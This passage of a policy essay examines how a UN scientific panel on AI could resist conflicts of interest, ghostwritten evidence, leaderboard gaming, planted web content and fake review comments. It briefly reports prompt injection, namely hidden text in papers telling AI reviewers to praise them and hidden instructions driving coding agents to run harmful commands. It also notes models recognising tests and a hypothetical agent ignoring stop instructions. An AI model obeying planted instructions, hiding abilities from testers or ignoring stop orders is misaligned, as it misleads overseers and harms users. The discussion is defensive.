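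Governments keep asking the same people because few scientists have Bengio's standing, and someone who has already led one international report knows how to finish another on time. Limiting how many posts one person can hold would waste that experience. The panel would do better to list members' other roles beside their names and have co-chairs sit out the discussion of any report they led.

### How other bodies handle conflicts

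The IPCC had no formal conflict-of-interest policy until 2011, more than twenty years after it was founded. The current version, IPCC (2024), defines a conflict as a current interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give any person or organisation an unfair advantage. Authors, review editors, elected leaders and technical staff must declare significant jobs, consultancies, investments, patents and research support on a form before they start, and report changes every year. Past interests do not count if they can no longer reasonably affect behaviour.

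The IPCC distinguishes such conflicts from strongly held views, which it calls bias and handles by balancing the author team. A person has a conflict if they stand to make "a direct and material gain" from what a report says, and they must resolve it, for example by selling shares or leaving the relevant discussions. The elected leaders of each working group check authors' forms and can pass hard cases to a committee of the IPCC's senior leaders and two lawyers from its parent agencies. The committee may let an author with an unresolvable conflict stay if that author makes a unique contribution, but it must publish the conflict and its reasons for the exception.

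Everything else remains confidential, and the secretariat destroys the forms five years after the assessment cycle ends. This probably makes people more candid, especially about family and money, but it also means that colleagues judge one another with no outsider watching.

Bias and conflict of interest are harder to tell apart in practice. In May 2011 the IPCC released a report on renewable energy and said in a press statement that renewables could supply close to 80% of the world's energy by mid-century. The figure came from a scenario by Greenpeace and a trade association for renewable energy. Sven Teske, a Greenpeace employee who had led work on the scenario, was also a lead author of the chapter that assessed it. He would have made no money directly from the figure, but it seemed to support his employer's campaigns. AI researchers will often be in his position, because many of them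 work on the risks or benefits that the panel has to assess.

The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a database that anyone can search, as Tucker and colleagues note. The register did not stop the agency from consulting an expert with ties to a rival product when it assessed a drug for alcohol dependence. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the refusal of the drug because of those ties. The expert's declaration helped the company whose drug was refused make its case. A public register should work this way, by letting outsiders challenge conflicts of interest that the agency overlooked.

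The World Health Organization discloses its experts' interests before meetings and in reports. It learned how secrecy could hurt it during the 2009 flu pandemic, when it withheld the names of its emergency committee's members until the pandemic was over. In 2010 the *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that several scientists behind the organisation's earlier flu guidance had taken money from makers of flu drugs. The journalists did not prove that the money had changed the advice, but the organisation had to defend its experts' honesty when it wanted to discuss their evidence. The UN panel could easily end up in the same position.

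The EU went further for the scientific panel that helps enforce its AI Act. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) bars the panel's 60 experts from being employed by, or having a contract with, any company or other body that provides AI systems, both when they apply and throughout their two-year term. They must declare interests from the past five years, including support for the research institution where they work, and the Commission publishes the declarations with their CVs. It can dismiss an expert who no longer meets these conditions and appoint a replacement from a reserve list.

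For its own panel, the UN should adopt the EU's publicity and the IPCC's rule on exceptions. It needs the EU's full ban less, because the EU's experts help enforce a law against particular companies and can warn the Commission about a specific model. A UN panel member with a conflict of interest could distort what the panel writes, but could not help an employer escape a fine.

### Company scientists as authors

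The best-known dispute over industry authors arose at IPBES, the biodiversity body. Its team of some eighty experts assessing threats to pollinators included one scientist from Bayer and one from Syngenta. Both companies make neonicotinoids, insecticides that many researchers suspected of harming bees. In December 2014, *Biodiversity reports need author rules*, a letter in *Nature* by Axel Hochkirch, Philip McGowan and Jeroen van der Sluijs, objected that scientists paid by companies with a stake in the findings should not be lead authors. IPBES defended a mixed team, and a month later its member governments adopted a conflict-of-interest policy much like the IPCC's.

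The finished 2016 assessment went against the two companies' interests. It reported considerable evidence that neonicotinoids harm bees under controlled conditions, and some evidence of harm in the field. Two people among eighty may have had little influence, or the text might have been stronger without them. No one can rerun the assessment to find out. But IPBES had to defend its choice of authors for more than a year before anybody could read the assessment.

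The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, would exclude such people altogether. Its letter to the European Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), quotes the former American safety regulator David Michaels, who held that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." The letter argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and universities to influence regulators indirectly. If so, a ban on employees is too narrow, because a professor whose laboratory depends on a company's grants may be just as careful not to offend it. But a ban that also covered grants would exclude many of the people who know how the systems work.

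Developers' staff know things that outsiders cannot learn from published papers, such as which safety tests a company has tried and abandoned. But the panel can use only some of this knowledge, because its job is to review existing research and employees who have signed confidentiality agreements cannot share the most useful facts. They can still warn the panel that a popular test is misleading, but they can do this equally well by testifying as witnesses, who cannot vote on the conclusions or redraft them.

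A ban would also affect some countries more than others. Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. In countries where universities have little computing power, a foreign company may be one of the few places where a scientist can do advanced work. A ban could therefore exclude some of the experts the General Assembly wanted to add.

### Two middle ways

Morse and colleagues, who work mainly at the University of Oxford, propose separating the people who decide from those who inform them. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government would make the decisions. This rule would exclude current employees and well-paid consultants but not former employees. Below the committee, four working groups of 15 to 20 people each could include up to three experts with industry ties. Companies would have an advisory council that meets at least three times a year and comments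 on drafts, and civil society would have a separate council.

Under this plan, up to 12 industry-linked experts could take part, making up 15% to 20% of the working groups. That is a larger share than the 10% Oweke counted on the UN panel, but the plan limits their power more strictly. Its ban on government ties may be harder to apply, because in many countries almost every senior scientist is on the state's payroll. Yutaka Matsuo, for example, is a professor who also chairs an expert committee under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu works for Australia's national science agency.

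The EU has built something similar. Its AI Act created an Advisory Forum alongside the scientific panel, and companies sit on the forum openly as companies, without having to pretend to be neutral. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that in November 2026 the members elected two co-chairs for two years. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, represents the non-commercial members, and Catarina Nunes Santos of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents the commercial members.

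The Forum has met only twice, so it is too early to tell how well it works. One weakness is that its labels group small Portuguese firms that buy or adapt AI models with the large companies that build them, though the two may want quite different things. A UN version would need separate places for each. Even so, it seems right that companies should supply evidence and criticism under their own names, and that people without a stake should write the findings.

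### Drawing lots

Every method so far depends on somebody to pick the experts, which gives governments and companies a reason to lobby that person. The panel could instead hold a lottery, drawing 40 names from everyone who applied, and neither a government nor a company could influence the draw.

Suppose that 10% of 2,600 applicants secretly serve one interested party. A corrupt official free to choose the 40 experts could fill every seat from this group. A random draw of 40 would include four of them on average. The chance of drawing exactly *k* is close to C(40, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(40 − *k*), where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 40. Adding this up from *k* = 14 to 40 gives a chance of about two in 100,000 that the group gets at least 14 seats, enough to block a two-thirds decision.

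The party can improve its odds by sending in more applicants. The table assumes that the 2,340 honest ones stay the same.

| Share of the pool that is compromised | Compromised applicants | Average number among 40 members | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 260 | 4 | 2 in 100,000 |
| 20% | 585 | 8 | 2% |
| 30% | about 1,000 | 12 | 30% |
| 40% | 1,560 | 16 | 79% |

So 1,300 extra applications turn a negligible risk into a likely defeat. Because applying takes only a form and a three-page CV, the attack would be easy to mount. The cap of two per nationality would stop it if all the applicants came from one country, but not if a company recruited them in sixty. The UN would therefore have to check qualifications before the draw, which it would want to do anyway to keep out people who know nothing about AI. That brings back an official who can be lobbied, but deciding who is qualified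 gives that official much less power than deciding who gets a seat.

A plain draw could also produce 30 computer scientists and no lawyers. Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public debate a policy, prevent this with quotas, but quotas give people a reason to lie. If the UN reserved four of the 40 seats for experts on AI in farming and only eight applied, each of them would have a 50% chance of a seat, while the other 2,592 applicants would have a 1.4% chance. A ninth person who exaggerated some work on crops would raise their chance from 1.4% to 44%.

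In *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (2024), Flanigan, Liang and colleagues found that leximin, a widely used selection method, is highly vulnerable to such lies. Leximin makes the smallest chance of any volunteer as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. This is fair to people with rare characteristics, but it can give them very high chances of selection, which tempts others to pose as them. Flanigan and colleagues designed alternatives that penalise very high chances. With these, the most a liar can gain shrinks roughly in line with 1/*n*^(1 − 1/*p*), where *n* is the number of volunteers and a larger *p* means a heavier penalty. Four times as many volunteers cut the possible gain by about half at *p* = 2, and by about three quarters at very high *p*. Tests on data from eight real pools supported the theory.

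*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) shows that the strictest penalty can leave some honest volunteers with almost no chance of being selected. It proposes a compromise that avoids both very high and very low chances. All this work concerns people who misdescribe themselves one at a time. A bigger pool protects against them, but it doesn't help if the attacker controls the extra people.

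Drawing lots is a more promising way to choose the people who select the experts than to choose the experts themselves. Assessment bodies do not normally fill their seats by lot, and scientists would probably resist a draw that passed over the best person in a field. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, picks the ten voting members of its nominating committee at random from volunteers with a record of taking part. No more than two may have the same employer. The organisers announce in advance which public random numbers, such as lottery results, they will put into a published formula, so anyone can repeat the draw. The committee then chooses the organisation's leaders on merit.

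The UN could choose its reviewers in the same way, from scientists nominated by national academies, instead of letting the three bodies that staff the secretariat choose them. If 10% of the nominated scientists were compromised, they would make up a majority of the ten reviewers in about one draw in 6,800. Nobody would know whom to lobby until after the draw, and the reviewers could still pick the best person in each field.

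## Which evidence gets in, and who produced it

Even experts whom nobody could lobby would depend on the studies available to them. Suppose a company tests its product twenty times and publishes the eight tests that went well. A careful reader will find nothing wrong with those eight papers and will still think too highly of the product. An interested party may find selective publication easier than winning over an expert, and it affects every assessment body at once because they all read the same literature.

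### The glyphosate review

In April 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a long review of the safety of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. The listed authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, all worked outside the company. They concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". A busy assessor welcomes a review like this because three independent scientists seem to have already read the studies.

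But internal emails that became public through a lawsuit in 2017 show that Monsanto employees worked on the 2000 review. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes one in which a Monsanto official thanked seven employees for three years of "data collection, writing, review and relationship building" with the authors. She expected the paper to become the standard reference and planned to use it to defend Roundup worldwide. In 2015 a Monsanto scientist, William Heydens, suggested producing another paper cheaply by ghostwriting it. The company would do the writing, and outside scientists would "edit & sign their names so to speak". He reminded his colleagues that they had handled the 2000 review the same way.

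Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that Monsanto's involvement "did not rise to the level of authorship" (Undark, 2026). The paper thanked Monsanto staff for "scientific support", but few readers would have guessed from that that the staff had written any of it.

Other scientists cited the review 614 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). The campaign group GMWatch found more than 30 references to the review in a German agency's report for the EU's assessment of glyphosate. The EU's food safety agency said in 2017 that its conclusions would stand even if Monsanto had ghostwritten the review. The US Environmental Protection Agency has also cited the review, though a spokesman told The New Lede that the agency never relied on it.

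Both agencies may be right about that paper, but others may have been ghostwritten too. Taylor & Francis is investigating two later reviews that also found glyphosate safe, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Larry Kier and David Kirkland signed the first, from 2013, and Helmut Greim led the second, from 2015. Heydens had named all three men in his email as possible signatories. According to Mother Jones' *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026), an internal memo shows that the EPA had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote the 2013 paper and kept relying on it without telling the public. Kirkland denies any ghostwriting, and Greim's paper openly listed a Monsanto employee as a co-author. If the allegations are true, an assessor who dropped the 2000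 review and relied on the other two would have gained very little.

The journal retracted the 2000 review in late November 2025, eight years after the emails became public. Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in New Zealand, and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes had requested the retraction in July. The editor, Martin van den Berg, told Retraction Watch that nobody had complained to him before. In his notice, he objected to the unnamed Monsanto co-writers and to conclusions about cancer that relied entirely on the company's unpublished studies, although other studies existed. He also wrote that Monsanto may have paid the authors without their disclosing it (Nestle, 2026).

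In July 2026 Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, called the retraction censorship because the editor had shown no scientific flaw. The 66 signatories include many university toxicologists, but also employees of Dow and several consulting firms, Greim himself, and the current editor of the journal that published the two papers under investigation. These ties do not make their argument wrong, and Monsanto's ghostwriters may have reached the right answer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, but the EPA considers it unlikely to cause cancer, and Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, argues that the existing data show little sign of a link.

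But assessors had no independent check, though they had treated the review as one. Borgert and colleagues also argue that Williams and his co-authors left out some studies because they lacked access to other proprietary data, and that they disclosed this. If so, the review covered what Monsanto chose to show its authors, and they could not have fixed that by being honest.

The tobacco industry had worked this way for decades. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. *Monsanto's Ghostwriting to Influence Science and Media* cites court documents showing that the Tobacco Institute, a lobby group, paid Gio Gori $30,077 in 1991 for a paper on tobacco smoke in the same journal that published the glyphosate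 review. Gori edited the journal from 2002 to 2009 and signed the editorial against the retraction. *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (Kaurov and Oreskes, Undark, 2025) cites an analysis of the tobacco and nicotine papers the journal published between January 2013 and June 2015. Authors with industry ties had written 96% of them, and none reached a negative conclusion. The journal has since changed editors and now refuses work supported by tobacco companies. Krimsky (2018) lists lawsuits over lead, asbestos, vinyl chloride and medicines that exposed similar conduct. An assessment body can't seize a company's emails, so it should expect to miss most cases of this kind.

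### What AI developers control

Researchers need the developer's permission to test an unreleased AI model, whereas any laboratory can buy weedkiller and test it. Even after a model's release, the developer usually keeps its inner workings and usage records private. Kalkar and colleagues write that the leading developers largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees. Outside testers have had limited access and very little time. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges, but disagreements soon arose over what the evaluators may publish.

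Testers' access to models matters more as the models improve. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that models more often recognise when someone is testing them, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A tester who can only type questions and read answers would struggle to detect that a model has recognised the test.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI acknowledges that assurance that advanced AI is safe "largely depends on developer goodwill". For this it cites the International AI Safety Report, which the panel's own co-chair led.

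The reference list only partly supports the complaint by Tucker and colleagues that the panel relies on developers and people close to them. Of its 386 entries, roughly 35 come from AI developers, about 9%, and around a dozen of those merely document particular models in a passage about open-source AI. But a few entries carry most of the weight in the panel's account of how fast AI is improving:

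- **Humanity's Last Exam**, a test of expert knowledge: the scores come from Scale AI, a company that sells training data to developers. Meta bought 49% of it in 2025.
- **FrontierMath**, a mathematics test: the scores come from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for the test and had access to most of the problems, which Epoch AI disclosed only once OpenAI had announced a record score.
- **The length of tasks that AI can complete**: the estimates come from METR, a non-profit that often depends on developers for early access to their models.
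- **The share of developers' new code that AI writes**, which the panel gives as 75%: the only source is a blog post by Google's chief executive.

So much of this evidence can fairly be called "close to developers", but developers produced only some of it. The first three sources may well be the best available, and the panel has no laboratory of its own, but it could still have told readers which figures depended on a developer's money or cooperation. The figure for code is the weakest of the four because it rests on one company's own account, yet the panel applies it to "AI developers" in general.

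### Testing in private and publishing the best score

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published by Shivalika Singh and colleagues in April 2025, shows how selective publication can distort a public ranking. It examines Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, which developers often quote when they launch a model. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models appear in the ranking, so they too had an interest in the result.

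"The Leaderboard Illusion" (Singh et al., 2025) analysed about two million comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. The site had allowed a few large companies to test many versions privately and publish only the score they wanted. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. A company can use such data to train its models to please the site's voters.

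Private testing raises a score even if no version is better than the others. Visitors' votes vary by chance, so each score contains a random error. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, their scores differed by 17 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of *σ* points, the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions will score on average about 1.5*σ* above its true level, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 2*σ* above it. If *σ* is 10 points, a company that tests 27 versions can expect to gain about 20 points without improving its model. The error shrinks as votes accumulate, and the site can remove the advantage by discarding the test votes and starting again at release.

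The site's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and underestimated the share of open models. They argued that any developer could submit more versions, so a company that submitted fewer had no grounds to call this unfair. They also saw no sense in publishing scores for unreleased models that nobody else could check. This last point is reasonable, but the site could publish the number of versions a company had tested without the scores.

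Meta had given critics a good example that same month by entering a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation and had not released. That version ranked second, while the one people could download ranked around thirtieth when the site tested it. The operators then tightened their rules on which versions a developer may enter. The project has since become a company, now called Arena, which investors valued at $1.7 billion in January 2026. It sells evaluation services to AI developers, so it earns money from companies it ranks.

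Developers can test several versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best score. The UN panel's reference list does not include Arena's ranking, but developers can do the same with any test they run themselves. A body that cites a score should ask how many versions the developer tried.

### AI tools that search and summarise

An IPCC report covers tens of thousands of papers, more than any team of volunteers can read. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the German research institute SWP, identifies three tasks the IPCC could give to AI: finding the literature, drafting a synthesis of it, and answering questions about the finished report. It considers how these uses might develop in four imagined futures that differ in how much people trust AI and how much of the work AI does.

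The UN Scientific Panel on AI reports that AI can cut the work of screening papers by about 60% in some settings, though its only source is one study in a dentistry journal. Suppose a body finds 10,000 papers and a tool rejects 6,000 as irrelevant. If 1% of the rejected papers were in fact relevant, staff who read a random 300 of the rejected papers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one relevant paper (1 − 0.99^300), and would then know that the tool needed another look. A random check works less well if the tool's mistakes all concern one small group, such as studies in Portuguese, so staff should also sample separately by language and region.

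The choice of databases a tool may search also affects which evidence gets in. Buck and colleagues warn that a tool confined to peer-reviewed databases may leave out Indigenous knowledge and reports not published in journals. This would be a serious gap for a body assessing AI, because many safety tests and accounts of incidents appear only on websites. A tool that favours journals and highly cited papers would also have ranked the glyphosate review near the top. Kaurov and Oreskes found it among the 0.1% most cited works on glyphosate, and most papers citing it did not mention where it came from.

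Using AI to draft summaries is riskier than using it to search, because experts who start from a fluent summary may check whether each sentence is true but forget to ask what is missing. The companies that sell the best summarising tools also make the products that an AI assessment body assesses, a problem the IPCC does not have. The body could give the same papers to tools from rival developers, or to an open model that it runs itself, and have a person examine every important difference.

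A body that refuses to use AI will still have to deal with other people's use of it. Buck and colleagues expect groups with an agenda to produce "shadow versions", rival assessments that AI writes from the same literature. They ask whether each chapter team should prepare its own AI version and explain where the team's judgement differs from it. This would be tiring and, they say, perhaps demoralising for the authors, but it might be worth doing for the few findings opponents are most likely to attack. The IPCC would need its member governments to agree on any general AI policy by consensus. The UN panel's members can write their own policy, and they could publish it before their 2027 report.

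### Content planted for AI systems

People who want to influence an AI tool can publish material for it to find. The best-known example is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages and attract few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that it had tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers.

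A later study found a much smaller effect. In the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported putting 13 questions to four chatbots and collecting 416 answers. Of these, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda websites, often with a warning about them. The references appeared mostly on subjects that reliable sources had covered little. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information, and that the evidence did not show successful manipulation. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions.

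The two studies tested different systems with different questions, so neither percentage applies to AI tools in general. Developers have also replaced most of those models since. The later study seems the better guide because others can check its method, but it should offer an assessment body only limited reassurance. Such a body often has to examine subjects on which few people have written, such as a new type of AI agent or accidents in a country with little research. On those subjects, a few planted pages could make up much of what a tool finds.

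Some planted text contains instructions for an AI tool rather than false information. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 draft papers in which authors had hidden text telling AI reviewers to judge the work favourably. The UN Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which hidden instructions got AI coding agents to run harmful commands in up to 84% of attempts. Those agents had broad control over a computer, which a literature tool does not need. A body can limit the damage by preventing its tool from sending messages or changing files, removing text invisible to human readers, and requiring a person to open the original source before any claim enters the draft.

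### Provenance, and leaving studies out

Provenance is the record of who produced, paid for and controlled a piece of evidence. For each study behind a main finding, a body could publish who funded it, who wrote the text, who held the data and who could have stopped publication. For a study of an AI model, the record also needs to include the model's exact version and the terms on which the researchers got access. The body has to ask specific questions, because "Did anyone employed by an interested party draft or edit the text?" is much harder to evade than a request to acknowledge support.

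Authors can still lie, but a precise false answer gives an editor clear grounds for retraction. Staff should also check the reference list against a database of retracted papers shortly before publication and every few months afterwards. This check would not have caught the glyphosate review between 2017 and 2025, so the record should also include serious allegations that a journal has not yet settled.

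A body can then test whether a conclusion depends on interested parties by recalculating it without their studies. Suppose ten studies of equal size count how many times per 1,000 tasks an AI agent ignores an instruction to stop. The agent's developer funded six of them. Five of these used short tasks and found 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 failures, and the sixth used long tasks and found 9. Of the four independent studies, one used short tasks and found 3, and the other three used long tasks and found 10, 11 and 12.

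| Average failures per 1,000 tasks | Developer-funded | Independent | All studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 3 (five studies) | 3 (one study) | 3 |
| Long tasks | 9 (one study) | 11 (three studies) | 10.5 |
| All tasks | 4 | 9 | 6 |

The average across all ten studies is 6 failures. Without the six studies the developer paid for, it rises to 9, so the result clearly depends on who paid. Most of the difference arose because the developer mainly paid for studies of short tasks, where its agent does well. The difference is not good evidence that the developer's researchers hid failures, because they found exactly what the independent researchers found on short tasks and came fairly close on long ones.

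The body should therefore report that the agent ignored about 3 instructions per 1,000 on short tasks and about 10 on long ones, rather than give a single figure of 6 or 9. It should add that almost all the evidence on short tasks came from the developer. Permanently excluding the six studies would also make the estimate less certain. If all ten studies were equally precise, keeping only four would multiply the standard error by √(10/4), an increase of about 58%.

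Company funding alone does not make a study wrong. A company can pay for a sound experiment, and sometimes nobody else can afford one. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017), in a review for the medical research network Cochrane, found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favourable results 27% more often than others. The sponsored studies' methods looked no worse by the usual checks, and looked better at keeping participants and researchers unaware of who received which treatment. Bias can enter through the choice of question, the comparison or the decision to publish, so checking the methods will not always reveal it. But an automatic ban on company studies would give more influence to other interested parties, such as a competitor or campaign group that funded the remaining studies.

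Recalculating without certain studies cannot recover results that a company never published. Developers could register important tests before running them, as researchers already do with clinical trials, so that outsiders can see which results are missing. Independent researchers also need to be able to repeat a test, which they cannot do if the developer has changed or withdrawn the model. A developer that wants an assessment body to rely on a result should keep the tested version of the model available to qualified testers for a few years.

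Developers' goodwill is a poor basis for such access, and the law is only beginning to replace it. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. A California law passed in September 2026 lets the state recognise independent evaluators but does not oblige any company to use one. The UN panel cannot compel a developer to open its models, but it can ask governments with that power to share their testers' findings. It can also mark every important claim that no outsider has had enough access to check.

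## Open review of drafts

Even experts who weigh evidence carefully will miss some studies and misread others. They can catch many of these mistakes by letting outsiders read a draft, but this also gives interested parties an early look at the text and a chance to change it.

### How the IPCC does it

Anyone can apply to review an IPCC report. For a special report on cities in 2025, applicants filled in an online form, promised to keep the draft confidential, declared their expertise and chose which chapters to read, according to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025). Staff then approved the forms. Under the IPCC's rules (IPCC, 2024), they turn away only people who cannot show any relevant qualification.

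Reviewers send written comments on a first draft, which may concern one sentence or a whole chapter. The authors revise the text, and experts and governments comment on a second draft. The authors must answer every comment on both drafts in writing, and the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and answers along with the final report. Each chapter also has review editors, senior scientists who check that the authors have properly considered the substantive comments. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on its sixth assessment:

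| Report | First draft | Second draft | Final government review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | 23,462 | 51,387 | 3,158 | 78,007 |
| Impacts and adaptation | 16,348 | 40,293 | 5,777 | 62,418 |
| Cutting emissions | 21,703 | 32,555 | 4,954 | 59,212 |
| Synthesis of all three | none | 6,841 | none | 6,841 |

The physical science report had 234 lead authors, so the first two drafts brought in about 320 comments per author. One lead author, the historian Paul Edwards, describes the experience in *Peer Review* (2022). Staff needed about four months to send out the first draft, wait eight weeks for comments and compile the results. By then the authors had rewritten much of the text, so they had to work out which comments still applied. Edwards calls the workload "a very rude shock", but writes that the review dramatically improved the draft. Even some very active reviewers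 with no scientific affiliation or publications found significant errors. In a survey reported by the IPCC (2023), authors complained of outdated tools that made them merge spreadsheets and sometimes answer the same comment twice.

The IPCC introduced review editors in 1999, after critics had accused the second assessment's authors of improperly changing a chapter. The charge was false, but the rules had not made clear how a review should end. The editors are volunteers too, and Edwards found one of the three on his own chapter exceptionally diligent and the other two less so. *IPCC Review Editors Comments Online*, a post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of the IPCC, examined 43 review editors' reports from the fourth assessment's volume on impacts. All but five were the same form letter, with "YES" under each question. Those editors may have done their work well, but nobody can tell from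 their reports. Review editors could instead list the comments they thought the authors had answered badly.

Reviewers also have more success correcting facts than changing a report's basic assumptions. When the IPCC prepared its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, many reviewers were uneasy about how it presented burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. The authors kept the presentation, in part by arguing that their mandate did not let them prescribe policy. Edwards admits he sometimes used this argument. An AI panel could dismiss a complaint about its emphasis on catastrophic risk in the same way, so the review editors should check most closely any answer that appeals to the mandate.

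### One reviewer with 1,898 comments

Vincent Gray, a retired coal researcher from New Zealand who did not believe that greenhouse gases were harming the climate, wrote that he had submitted 1,898 comments on the IPCC's fourth assessment. The blogger Dave Semeniuk found that about 55% of the 1,157 comments on the chapter about the causes of warming were rejected, and that around 90% of the rejected ones came from Gray. If Semeniuk's rough count is right, Gray's rejected comments made up about half of all comments on the chapter.

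Gray did not change the main conclusion. The final report (2007) still found it "very likely" that human greenhouse gas emissions had caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. Two other sceptics then used the chapter's high rejection rate to suggest that the authors had ignored their critics, but didn't mention that one person had written most of the rejected comments. In RealClimate's *Transparency of the IPCC process* (2007), a climate scientist reported that the authors had rejected some obvious nonsense but accepted plenty of critical points. The IPCC had published all the comments, so anyone could check these claims.

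Gray seems to have had more influence earlier. By his account, he pointed out during the second assessment that nobody had ever validated a climate model, and the authors then replaced "validation" with "evaluation" throughout a chapter. If so, the IPCC got a reasonable correction from a hostile reviewer, which it would have missed if it had banned him.

Vincent Gray often introduced himself as an IPCC expert reviewer when he attacked the organisation, according to DeSmog's *Vincent Gray (Deceased)*. The IPCC now warns that registering as a reviewer is not a qualification and does not make anyone more credible elsewhere. An AI panel should print the same warning on its registration page, because companies and campaigners will also want the title of reviewer.

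### A leaked draft

In December 2012 the American blogger Alec Rawls posted the second draft of the fifth assessment's physical science report online. Rawls had signed up as an expert reviewer, according to The Independent's *Bid to heap blame on sunspots for climate change has backfired*. He justified the leak by arguing that a "taxpayer funded report" belonged in the public domain, as CCCEP's *Desperate shenanigans as climate change ‘sceptics’ try to misrepresent IPCC report* records. He took a sentence about cosmic rays as an admission that the sun had a much larger role in global warming. One of the report's lead authors called that reading "completely ridiculous" in Carbon Brief's *IPCC draft report published online* (2012).

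The leak added no comments to the review. The comment period had closed two weeks earlier, with 31,422 comments from 800 experts and 26 governments, according to the IPCC's *Unauthorized posting of the draft of the Working Group I contribution* (2012). When another blogger later leaked drafts of the report on impacts, the IPCC explained that comments in blogs would not count, according to Skeptical Science.

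The authors did drop the wording that Rawls had highlighted, which suggested that the observations implied some mechanism that amplified the sun's effect, possibly through cosmic rays and clouds. The final chapter mentioned such mechanisms only as proposals and concluded that cosmic rays had influenced clouds too weakly to have a detectable effect on the climate over the last century. The authors had not yet answered the review comments when Rawls posted the draft, so ordinary review may have prompted the change. The report's main finding on human influence was firmer than in 2007.

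A draft is hard to keep secret among hundreds of strangers. If each of 800 reviewers has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 55% (1 − 0.999^800). An AI panel should expect a leak and may do better to publish its draft openly. Journalists would sometimes report provisional findings as final, but an opponent could not gain attention by revealing a secret passage. Rawls posted whole chapters, so other people could read the text around his sentence and rebut him within about a day. That would have been much harder if he had released only the sentence.

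### Eighteen million fake comments

Gray and Rawls both used their own names. The best-documented case of mass fake comments came in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The FCC received about 22 million comments. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, found in *Fake Comments* (2021) that about 18 million were fake.

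Large broadband companies had spent $4.2 million on a campaign for repeal, which produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments. They worked through a trade group, which hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with rewards such as gift cards. But the firms mostly submitted comments under the names of real people who had never agreed. According to the report, the campaign's organisers wanted the FCC's chairman to be able to point to a large number of comments when he repealed the rules.

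Another 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality. A 19-year-old computer science student in California submitted more than 7.7 million of them using software that generated names and addresses, nearly matching the output of a campaign that cost millions of dollars.

Three marketing firms, Fluent, React2Media and Opt-Intelligence, agreed to pay a total of $4.4 million, and in 2023 three more companies agreed to pay $615,000. James did not penalise the broadband companies, because her investigators found no evidence that they knew about the fraud. This outcome gives future sponsors a reason not to ask how a contractor finds its supporters. An assessment body could remove that incentive by requiring anyone who pays for a comment campaign to register it and take responsibility for what its contractors submit.

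The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017. Its chairman, Ajit Pai, had said beforehand that the number of comments mattered less than their substance. The fake comments therefore probably did not decide the outcome, but they made it harder to find the real ones. In 2018 Ryan Singel of Stanford University studied about 800,000 comments that were not form letters or near copies, and found that 99.7% of them opposed repeal.

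### When AI writes the comments

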